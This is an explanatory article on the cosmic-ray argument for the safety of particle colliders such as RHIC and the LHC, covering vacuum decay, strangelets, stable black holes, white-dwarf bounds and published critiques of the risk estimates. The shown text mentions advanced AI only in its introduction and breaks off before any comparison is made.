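# The cosmic-ray argument for collider safety and the lack of an equivalent for AI

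## The cosmic-ray argument for collider safety

The cosmic-ray argument is that a particle collider is safe because natural collisions of equal or higher energy have happened many times without disaster. Physicists relied on it most publicly in 2008, shortly before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The argument depends on a natural experiment, which is a test that natural processes have already run and whose result anyone can observe without taking the risk. Similar evidence would be reassuring for other untried technologies, including advanced AI (AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work), but whether it is available depends on what made the argument work for colliders.

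### Colliders, cosmic rays and three fears

A collider drives two beams of particles in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light and makes them cross inside detectors, which record the debris. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, often much heavier than the ones that collided. The LHC mostly collides protons, but switches to lead nuclei for part of each year. It circulated its first beams in September 2008. CERN switched it off in June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030.

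Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that arrive from space and usually strike an atom high in the atmosphere. Physicists measure their energies in electronvolts (eV) and teraelectronvolts (TeV), where one TeV is a trillion eV. The LHC was designed to accelerate each proton to 7 TeV. The most energetic cosmic rays on record carried about 10²⁰ eV, or 100 million TeV.

An LHC collision releases little energy by everyday standards, about as much as two mosquitoes flying into each other. It is unusual because that energy is concentrated in a very small space. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if total energy were the measure of danger, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment.

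The fears were mainly about three hypothetical outcomes, one of which was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might push a small region into a lower one. That region would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Another was the strangelet, a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might convert one after another into more strange matter. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, worked out that converting the whole Earth would leave a single strangelet with roughly the planet's mass and a radius of about 100 metres.

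The last concern was microscopic black holes, which colliders could make if gravity became strong at very short distances, as some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once. The worry was that it might instead survive and grow by absorbing the matter around it.

### Where the argument came from

The cosmic-ray argument predates the LHC. In the 1970s, some physicists wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, might create a super-dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow its surroundings. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) reprints a one-page position paper from 1979 that rebutted the idea. The position paper gave theoretical reasons and also a practical one, that cosmic rays of similar energy had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without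 any such disaster.

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees made the argument quantitative for vacuum decay. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that they asked whether future accelerators might create conditions that had never occurred naturally on Earth, and that they looked for the answer in collisions between cosmic rays in space. Hut extended the work to heavy nuclei the following year.

The argument reached a wider public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Readers of *Scientific American* wrote in, worried about black holes, a London newspaper ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and the laboratory's director asked four physicists (Jaffe and colleagues) for a review. Dar and colleagues, working at CERN, wrote their own review, in which they called the comparison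 with natural collisions the "standard answer" to such fears about new accelerators.

The LHC raised similar fears and also underwent safety reviews. Walter Wagner, one of the 1999 letter-writers, and Luis Sancho filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the machine, according to Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008). CERN's management asked five physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), to update its 2003 safety study. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

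Four of the five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, twenty outside scientists who advise its governing council, then reviewed the report. Five members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined it in detail, and CERN (2008) announced that the full committee unanimously agreed with them.

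These reviewers were external to CERN, but one of the five, Peter Braun-Munzinger, had co-written the survey of particle production that the LSAG report cites in its case on strangelets. That is a fair reason to look closely at the strangelet section, but it matters less for the central count, which anyone can redo.

### Matching the energies

Cosmic-ray collisions should be compared with the LHC's by centre-of-mass energy, the energy available to make new particles. Comparing the energies of the moving particles would be misleading, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target while the LHC's beams meet head-on. The momenta of two equal beams cancel, so the whole 7 + 7 = 14 TeV is available. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, the debris must carry the original momentum forward, and most of the energy goes into that motion.

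The size of the loss follows from special relativity. In units where the speed of light is 1, the square of the total energy minus the square of the total momentum is the same for every observer, and equals the square of the centre-of-mass energy. Take a cosmic ray of energy E hitting a particle of mass m at rest. The total energy is E + m, and the momentum of so fast a particle is very nearly E. So the square of the centre-of-mass energy is about (E + m)² − E², in which the term 2Em dwarfs everything else:

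centre-of-mass energy ≈ √(2Em)

A proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV. For a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ eV (10⁸ GeV), the formula gives √(2 × 10⁸ × 0.94) ≈ 14,000 GeV, or 14 TeV, which is the LHC's design energy. Only 14 TeV of the cosmic ray's 100,000 TeV can go into making anything new.

Collision energy grows with the square root of a cosmic ray's energy, so a ray with a thousand times more energy yields only about thirty times more collision energy. Even so, the most energetic cosmic rays hitting Earth collide at centre-of-mass energies of over 100 TeV, according to *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008).

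### Counting the collisions

Ellis and colleagues start from the measured flux of cosmic rays with energies of at least 10¹⁷ eV, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, or one per square centimetre every 600,000 years or so. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 of these cosmic rays hit the planet every second. Over 4.5 billion years, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, that adds up to more than 3 × 10²² collisions.

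The LHC's designers expected about a billion proton collisions per second in each of its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, for about ten million seconds a year. Over about a decade, that makes 10¹⁷ collisions per detector. Ellis and colleagues divide the cosmic-ray total by the LHC total and conclude that the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

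CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons* reports that ATLAS and CMS had each received 54 million billion collisions (5.4 × 10¹⁶) when the LHC's last run ended in June 2026, about half the number assumed in the original plan. The upgraded collider will produce far more, but even if a programme produced ten times as many as originally planned, cosmic rays would still have caused ten thousand times more collisions on Earth.

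The Sun has about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone the equivalent of about 10⁹ LHC programmes of cosmic-ray collisions. The Milky Way has roughly 10¹¹ stars of similar size, and the visible universe has roughly 10¹¹ similar galaxies. Together, these stars have undergone the equivalent of about 10³¹ programmes so far, with another 3 × 10¹³ every second.

These numbers are approximate, and they assume that the cosmic rays are protons, which could be quite wrong. If they are instead nuclei with A protons and neutrons in total, those particles share the energy, so a nucleus needs A times as much energy as a proton to match the LHC. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly as the square of that energy, so only about 1/A² as many nuclei reach the required energy. Each brings A particles to the collision, so the count drops by a factor of about A. For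 iron, with A = 56, this reduces the estimate for Earth from a hundred thousand programmes to a couple of thousand. *The safety of the LHC*, CERN's summary for the public, overstates the number as "about a million", but the conclusion holds with either figure.

### Vacuum decay

The argument from the number of cosmic-ray collisions applies most clearly to vacuum decay. A bubble of lower-energy space would expand and destroy everything around it, however fast its starting point was moving and wherever in the visible universe it began. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* makes this point explicitly. The relevant record is therefore the largest one, cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to 10³¹ LHC programmes, and it contains no sign of such an event.

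When two cosmic rays collide head-on in space, no energy is lost to forward motion, and Hut and Rees concluded that many such collisions had reached energies of up to 10²⁰ eV, about seven million times the LHC's. For heavy nuclei, Jaffe and colleagues updated the earlier work and estimated that 10⁴⁷ iron-iron collisions, at energies comparable to RHIC's, had occurred in the region of space and time from which effects could have reached us. RHIC expected to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. It uses gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays. Because both nuclei must be gold, the estimate falls by a factor of ten billion or more, but it still far exceeds RHIC's total.

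### Strangelets

Strangelets are harder to rule out because making one takes many quarks in a small space. Collisions between heavy nuclei therefore matter most, and the count of proton collisions on Earth is little evidence about those. The Earth's atmosphere is also a poor target because it consists of light gases. The Moon is better, with no atmosphere and plenty of iron at its surface. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron cosmic rays have struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times at or above the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon is still made of ordinary matter.

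Applying the lunar argument to a collider means assuming that iron collisions resemble gold or lead collisions, and that some of the strangelets would have survived their passage into the lunar soil. A fast strangelet might well break apart before it slowed down enough to do harm. Ellis and colleagues supported both assumptions with RHIC data. Collisions of copper, a close neighbour of iron, followed the same pattern as collisions of gold, and the speeds of the outgoing particles were spread at least as widely as the lunar argument had assumed.

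Their main case against strangelets, though, rests on what RHIC's detectors measured in the years after 2000, not on cosmic rays. The relative numbers of different particles, including rare ones with three strange quarks, matched a simple model in which everything emerges from a heat bath at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet, like a nucleus, would break up at tens of billions of degrees. They liken making one in such a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. A strangelet also needs a surplus of matter over antimatter to form, and the density of that surplus falls as collision energy rises. For both reasons, the LHC should be less likely to produce strangelets than RHIC, and RHIC less likely than the machines before it.

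In the heat-bath model, each additional proton or neutron makes a nucleus a few hundred times rarer. An ordinary nucleus with ten of them is estimated to be 3 × 10⁻²⁵ times as common as single protons and neutrons. By the same estimate, the chance of the LHC producing even one such nucleus this way over its entire heavy-ion programme is about 10⁻¹³. A strangelet of the same size should be rarer still. Experiments had confirmed the model only for much lighter nuclei, so the estimate is an extrapolation, but it would have to be wrong by many powers of ten to matter. CERN reported in 2011 that the first lead collisions at the LHC had confirmed the key ingredients of the estimate.

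Direct searches for strangelets add less support than one might expect, so the argument depends mainly on the heat-bath model. In *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 61 million of the most violent gold collisions and found no candidate. For strangelets above a certain mass, this set an upper limit on production of between a few per million and a few per ten million collisions. Ellis and colleagues expected about 10¹⁰ relevant lead collisions at the LHC, where the same limit alone would allow thousands of strangelets.

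### Fast products and slow products

The comparison has a weak point in the case of microscopic black holes. Ellis and colleagues concede that there is "one significant difference" between cosmic-ray collisions and those at the LHC, which comes from the cosmic ray's momentum. If a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ eV turned all 14 TeV of available energy into one heavy object, that object would carry the incoming particle's full momentum and leave the collision at within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light. At the LHC the momenta of the beams cancel, so the same object could be almost at rest.

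The difference does not matter for some hypothetical products. A magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, would interact so strongly with ordinary matter that the Earth would stop it at any speed. The Earth would also stop an electrically charged black hole, and most black holes would start out charged because the quarks that formed them are charged. If cosmic rays made stable, charged black holes, billions of them would have built up inside the Earth and the Sun by now, with no visible effect.

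The Earth's long survival doesn't show that it would be safe for the LHC to produce a stable black hole with no charge. One produced by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and out into space, while a slow one from the LHC could stay inside the Earth. Such a black hole would have to escape the evaporation that theory predicts and also lose its charge, and according to the paper, no known consistent theory allows both.

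## Stable black holes and the survival of dense stars

A microscopic black hole made by a cosmic-ray collision at LHC energies would carry more than 10⁸ GeV of momentum. If it had no electric charge, only gravity could slow it down, and Giddings and Mangano estimated that it would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth. It would lose most of its speed only after passing through about three million kilometres of rock, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter.

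Most black holes from the LHC would leave the Earth too. When quarks and gluons from the protons collide, they rarely have equal and opposite momenta, so the black hole would usually move faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second. But a small fraction could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

The LSAG relied on a paper by Giddings and Mangano for its conclusions about black holes. They gave three reasons why the LHC would be safe even if it produced black holes. The black holes should decay at once. If they didn't, most would be charged, and the Earth and the Sun have already survived charged ones. If they were stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars would show that they were not dangerous.

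### Decay and electric charge

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass. A black hole light enough for the LHC to make should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. No experiment has detected this radiation, and Hawking's derivation relied on assumptions about extremely high frequencies that are probably wrong. But physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways, and the effect also appears in models where sound waves replace light.

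A more general argument doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, any decay that no conservation law forbids will happen. A black hole that formed from quarks and gluons has no conserved property that they lacked, so nothing prevents it from turning back into particles of the same kind. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) add that even if a tiny black hole failed to radiate, it should start to do so once it had grown a little, and would then lose mass faster than it gained it.

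If black holes were stable after all, how easily matter could stop them would depend on their charge. A charged black hole loses energy in matter much as a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) does, whatever happens inside it. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop black holes with a single unit of charge up to a mass of about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop them up to masses well above 100 TeV.

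A black hole could lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles and antiparticles. The black hole absorbs the member of each pair that cancels its charge. This process rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so it is hard for one to occur without the other. But Giddings and Mangano found that the discharge takes place outside the horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. If physicists have misunderstood horizons, a black hole might conceivably be both neutral and stable. Giddings and Mangano thought this very unlikely, but spent most of their paper examining the possibility.

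### Growth inside the Earth

A stable black hole trapped in the Earth would at first capture atomic nuclei one at a time, whenever its pull overcame the electrical forces holding each in place. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, surrounding matter would flow in more like a liquid.

How long this accretion takes depends mainly on the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity changes from its higher-dimensional form to its ordinary one. Within that distance, gravity strengthens much faster as objects get closer. The black hole's pull beyond it is extremely weak, because it is just the ordinary gravity of a very small mass. A larger crossover radius therefore lets the black hole grow quickly for longer.

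The effect on the total time follows from a short calculation. In ordinary gravity, the distance from which a black hole draws in matter is proportional to its mass M. The area through which matter flows in is proportional to the square of that distance, so

dM/dt = kM²

where k depends on the surrounding material. Starting from a mass M₀, the black hole needs a time of about 1/(kM₀) to become very large. Most of that time passes near the start, while it is still small. Since M₀ is proportional to the crossover radius, doubling the radius halves the time.

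Giddings and Mangano found that this stage would take at least 3 billion years in the Earth if the crossover radius were 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom). The stage just before it would take about as long. The total of about 6 billion years is longer than the Sun's remaining life of around 5 billion.

These figures are deliberately pessimistic. The calculation assumes that rock flows into the black hole like a frictionless liquid and that the black hole absorbs every captured nucleus whole, and it ignores any electrical repulsion that would slow the growth. For stars, Giddings and Mangano instead assumed the slowest growth they could justify. Any error in these assumptions should therefore strengthen the case for safety, because slower growth inside the Earth would give the planet more time, and faster growth inside stars would make their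 survival harder to explain if such black holes existed.

Their results also depend little on what happens inside a black hole. To grow to a dangerous size, it must draw in matter from distances much larger than itself, where well-tested physics describes how the matter moves.

### The test from white dwarfs

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth. It is a useful test only if cosmic rays would produce black holes on it, the star would stop the black holes, and they would then consume it in less time than it is known to have existed.

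Cosmic rays can produce black holes only in a star with a fairly weak magnetic field, because in a strong field the charged rays radiate away their energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered only white dwarfs with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss. They also allowed for the possibility that all high-energy cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which would produce far fewer black holes than protons. Even then, and counting only the rays that hit the star steeply enough, a white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

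A black hole slows down inside the star by absorbing particles and by deflecting others with its gravity. The star can stop it only if the column density, the mass per square centimetre along its path, is high enough. For a white dwarf with the Sun's mass, the column density along the diameter is 13 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre. Stopping the heaviest black hole the LHC could make, at 14 TeV, requires 0.7 × 10¹⁵ in a theory with five dimensions (counting time as one) and 6.5 × 10¹⁵ with six. With seven, it requires about 20 × 10¹⁵, so the white dwarf must be at least 1.1 times as massive as the Sun. With eight or more, even the heaviest white dwarfs cannot stop it, but in those theories a black hole would take around 100 billion years to grow inside the Earth.

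Once a black hole has stopped, it grows about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth for the same crossover radius, because the star's matter is much denser and under far greater pressure. If the crossover radius is 15 ångströms or more, the black hole should consume the star within about 5 million years.

Astronomers know of suitable white dwarfs that are much older than that. Giddings and Mangano listed eight, four of them about a billion years old or more. One, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the Sun's mass, a magnetic field below 30,000 gauss and an age of at least a billion years. If dangerous black holes could form at LHC energies, this star should have disappeared long ago.

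The evidence from the Earth and from white dwarfs overlaps. Growth in the Earth is too slow to matter below a crossover radius of about 200 ångströms, and white dwarfs exclude stable black holes above about 15. Because the times are inversely proportional to the radius, the published figures can be scaled to three examples:

| Crossover radius | Fastest growth in the Earth | Slow-growth estimate for a white dwarf |
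|---|---|---|
| 10 ångströms | about 120 billion years | below the range of the white-dwarf bound |
| 100 ångströms | about 12 billion years | about 750,000 years |
| 300 ångströms | about 4 billion years | about 250,000 years |

At 10 ångströms, the Earth would long outlast the Sun, so the case for safety doesn't need white dwarfs. At 100 ångströms, either the Earth's lifetime or the survival of white dwarfs is enough to make the case. At 300 ångströms, a black hole could consume the Earth before the Sun dies, so the case depends on white dwarfs. But a black hole that stopped inside a white dwarf would then destroy it within a few hundred thousand years at most, and some white dwarfs have lasted thousands of times longer than that.

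The overlap matters less for much larger radii. In 2008, experiments still allowed a crossover radius of about 0.2 millimetres, for which the lower limit on the Earth's survival time falls to a few hundred thousand years. Slow growth provides no second argument in this range, although the conflict with the ages of white dwarfs is also greatest here.

### Neutron stars and the composition of cosmic rays

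Neutron stars are denser still, with roughly the Sun's mass in a ball about 20 kilometres across. A neutron star would slow a neutral black hole from near the speed of light within a fraction of a millimetre. But neutron stars' magnetic fields, around 10⁸ gauss or more, keep most of the cosmic rays that could make black holes from reaching the surface with enough energy to do so.

Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays hit the companion and produce neutral black holes, some of which travel into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. Over a billion years, the neutron star in a typical system receives as many black holes as about two million years of unobstructed cosmic-ray bombardment of the whole star would produce.

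That is a small exposure, so the result depends heavily on what cosmic rays are made of. Few iron nuclei have enough energy per proton or neutron to make a heavy black hole. If only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, the neutron star would receive about five 14 TeV black holes per million years of exposure, or ten in all, and with very few protons it might receive none.

Newer data on composition have weakened this bound, although Giddings and Mangano expected in 2008 that better data would strengthen it. The Pierre Auger Collaboration (2026), in *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV*, analysed 58,453 particle showers that its telescopes in Argentina had recorded over 17 years. A shower's depth of maximum is the point in the atmosphere where it contains the most particles, and heavier nuclei tend to reach it higher up. The average mass of cosmic rays rises with energy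 above about 10¹⁸·⁴ eV, and the collaboration reports strong evidence against the old assumption that the most energetic ones are mostly protons. Mayotte (2025), in *Measurement and Interpretation of UHECR Mass Composition at the Pierre Auger Observatory*, reached the same conclusion by combining data from several kinds of detector.

This weakens the neutron-star bound but has little effect on the overall case. The white-dwarf bound already allows for cosmic rays made entirely of iron. Neutron stars are the only stellar test for theories with eight or more dimensions, but in those theories black holes would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth.

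### Plaga's objections

A star's survival is reassuring only if whatever threatens the Earth would also destroy the star. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described a black hole that he thought could threaten the Earth without destroying the star. He used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking predicted, but radiate more strongly as they gain mass.

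In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within milliseconds. Its radiation is then strong enough to hold back the inflowing matter, so it stops growing and gives off as much energy as it absorbs. This is about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, 1,300 times the heat coming from the Earth's interior. In a white dwarf, the same kind of black hole would increase the star's energy output by only about a ten-thousandth, too little for astronomers to notice.

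Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that a black hole of the size Plaga assumed would emit about 0.1 microwatts, a factor of 10²³ below his figure. They said he had used the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and radius at a scale where extra dimensions make that relation wrong. Plaga answered that he had deliberately used Casadio and Harms's formula, and had needed the ordinary relation only to set that formula's scale.

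His answer doesn't remove the main difficulty, which is that the scenario assumes radiation is weaker than Hawking predicted but needs radiation vastly stronger than Hawking's formula gives for a black hole of that size. Casadio and Harms, with a colleague, later applied their own model to the LHC and argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga objected that they had left out some of the values that experiments allowed for one of the model's parameters.

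He also raised another problem with the white-dwarf test that is harder to dismiss. The stopping calculation assumes that a black hole's mass is at least three times the Planck mass, the scale at which gravity becomes strong in these theories. Below that, physicists cannot reliably predict how a black hole behaves, and it might interact too weakly for a white dwarf to stop it. According to Plaga, with six dimensions, the most worrying black holes could pass through a white dwarf even if the interaction were weaker than expected by less than a factor of ten.

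The reply from Giddings and Mangano did not address this point. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal scholar's study of such disputes, also notes that they answered only some of Plaga's arguments. Giddings and Mangano's original paper partly responds to the objection by arguing that the gravity that lets a black hole grow in the Earth should also slow it down in a star. That makes it harder for a black hole to pass through a white dwarf and still threaten the Earth, but it doesn't prove that none could. The objection therefore leaves some doubt about the stellar evidence, though not about the general quantum argument that such black holes should decay.

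### Searches at the LHC and a larger collider

Physicists have since looked for microscopic black holes at the LHC and found none. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, used collisions from 2016 to 2018 to exclude black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states*, used collisions from 2022 to 2024, at a slightly higher energy of 13.6 TeV, to look for black holes that would decay into an electron or muon and a jet (a narrow spray of particles). It found no significant excess and set the strongest limits so far on this kind of black hole, reaching 9.4 TeV.

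Both results make it less likely that the LHC can produce black holes. However, the searches are mainly for the particles that a decaying black hole gives off. A completely stable, neutral black hole would give off none, so the limits do not directly test the case for which Giddings and Mangano needed white dwarfs.

The stellar evidence also becomes weaker for more powerful machines. The proposed Future Circular Collider at CERN could eventually reach 100 TeV. A cosmic-ray proton would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match that, fifty times the energy needed to match the LHC, and such rays are thousands of times rarer. Any black holes they produced could also be heavier and harder to stop.

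Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a 100 TeV collider, focusing on theories with six dimensions, in which a black hole could consume the Earth before the Sun dies. They ruled out stable black holes that keep their charge. For neutral ones, white dwarfs provide a bound only if the Planck mass is below 7.3 TeV, but the collider could produce black holes at values up to about 14 TeV. Between those values, the survival of stars does not show that stable, neutral black holes would be harmless.

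Even if all cosmic rays were protons, the white-dwarf limit would rise only to 7.4 TeV, because a white dwarf cannot stop the faster black holes that protons would produce. The neutron-star limit depends more on the proportion of protons, rising from 4.1 TeV with 10% protons to 5.4 TeV with 100%, but it remains weaker. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggested that astronomers might close the gap by finding old neutron stars in the dense gas near the centre of the Milky Way, or by measuring the flux of neutrinos at energies above 10⁵ TeV.

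## How a convincing safety argument can fail

The gap in the stellar evidence for a 100 TeV collider was discovered long before anyone could build the machine. But critics found mistakes in the RHIC safety case only after physicists had published it and Brookhaven had used it to reassure the public.

### The limit on strangelets at RHIC

The strangelet scare of 1999 seems to have begun with an attempt to calm fears about black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces it to the physicist Frank Wilczek's reply to a reader's letter in *Scientific American*. Wilczek brought up strangelets, compared them to a fictional substance that freezes oceans on contact, and called a disaster "not plausible". He then co-wrote Brookhaven's official review with three others.

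Dar and colleagues wanted a limit on the risk that did not depend on theories of how heavy nuclei collide. They assumed the worst case, in which strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC's energy or above, and always emerge nearly at rest relative to the collision as a whole. Strangelets from RHIC would then be slow enough to survive, while those from cosmic rays hitting the Moon would fly off fast and break up. So they considered cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space with almost equal energies. Strangelets from these collisions would come to rest in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars.

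Let p be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that a star like the Sun has a chance of about 10¹⁶p of containing one. A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ such stars, so over 10 billion years strangelets would destroy an average of 2.5 × 10¹⁶p stars per year. Each would probably look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a new kind had raised that rate by half. So 2.5 × 10¹⁶p must be less than 2.5 × 10⁻³, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹.

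RHIC's designers expected 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year. The risk was therefore below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the planned ten years. Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", which does not follow. Over 500 million years the limit adds up to 1, so it doesn't rule out even the near-certain destruction of the Earth. They acknowledged that their method was about 50,000 times weaker for lead collisions at the LHC, where it would give a limit of about one in 10,000 per year.

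Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, told them about the error in January 2000. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000), he described a similar error in the first version of Brookhaven's review. Jaffe and colleagues had used the Moon's survival to put an upper limit on the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth. Under some assumptions, they could show only that the risk was no more than one in 10,000, and they had called this "a comfortable margin of error".

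Kent later guessed how they came to do this. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving them all would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, but almost no evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

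After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues recalculated the lunar limits and got values from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ over ten years, depending on the assumptions. They removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They still thought the theoretical arguments were enough to exclude a disaster, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". For example, a strangelet might last long enough to do harm at RHIC but decay in space before it became part of a star. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) adds that the Moon provides no limit if strangelets form only in collisions between two very heavy nuclei.

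According to Kent, Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the uncorrected report in April 2003. His own paper also had a mistake, overstating the weakest of the lunar limits by a factor of two until 2015.

### What risk is acceptable

A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, multiplied by the roughly 6 billion people alive at the time, gives 120 expected deaths. The weakest lunar limit gives 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the limit from supernovae could not justify running it. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists who had derived that limit, called the multiplication "absurd".

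For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. A disaster that killed everyone on Earth would cause the same number of expected deaths if its risk were about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count, and humanity could last as long as the Earth, he put the acceptable risk at around 10⁻²².

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare collider risks with the chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that one danger does not justify adding another, easily avoidable one. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but said its supporters would then have to argue that the benefits outweighed the risk, not that the risk was negligible.

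Kent's figures for expected deaths are upper limits, not predictions. The true risk may well be zero, and he did not examine whether theory alone could show that. He criticized the claim that the astronomical evidence was reassuring by itself.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a different problem, called an observation selection effect. The evidence is biased because only survivors can examine it. However often planets are destroyed, anyone who checks will find that their own planet still exists, so the Earth's long survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare.

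The problem is worst for vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would arrive without warning. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would see no sign of it.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the bias for strangelets and black holes by looking at objects whose destruction people on Earth could have survived and observed. The other planets of the solar system still exist, as do many stars more than 10 billion years old.

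For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike a region at random, once every τ years on average, its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were a billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to survive until 5 billion years after the Big Bang as until the Earth formed, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

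That puts the natural rate at about 10⁻⁹ a year or less. Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times more often than accelerators would, so the annual risk from accelerators came out below 10⁻¹². This limit applies only to dangers that natural events could also trigger.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that formation dates are no evidence about dangers that can destroy a planet only once it exists, because every planet's exposure to them begins when it forms. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use formation dates only for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it had a planet yet. Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, because the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review supported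 only a factor of ten. That would make the limit 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

Correcting for the bias revealed no new danger. But by the time Tegmark and Bostrom noticed it, RHIC had been running for five years.

### Different reasons for the same conclusion

Official reviews concluded in 1999, 2003 and 2008 that black holes posed no threat, but the reasons changed. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues argued that colliders could not make them. They calculated a ratio that reaches 1 when matter is dense enough to form a black hole, and found that it was at most 10⁻²² at RHIC. A second ratio, for the quantum effects of gravity, was about 10⁻³⁴. Larger accelerators would raise this second ratio, but Jaffe and colleagues called values anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

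Both calculations assumed that gravity at very short distances is as weak as its everyday strength implies. In theories with extra dimensions it could be far stronger, and by 2001 physicists were discussing black holes at the LHC as a way to test Hawking's prediction that they evaporate. According to Physics World, CERN's next review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), concluded that there was no reason to fear black holes or strangelets. Theorists writing in this period assumed that any black hole would evaporate at once. Critics asked whether it was wise to rely on an effect that nobody had observed.

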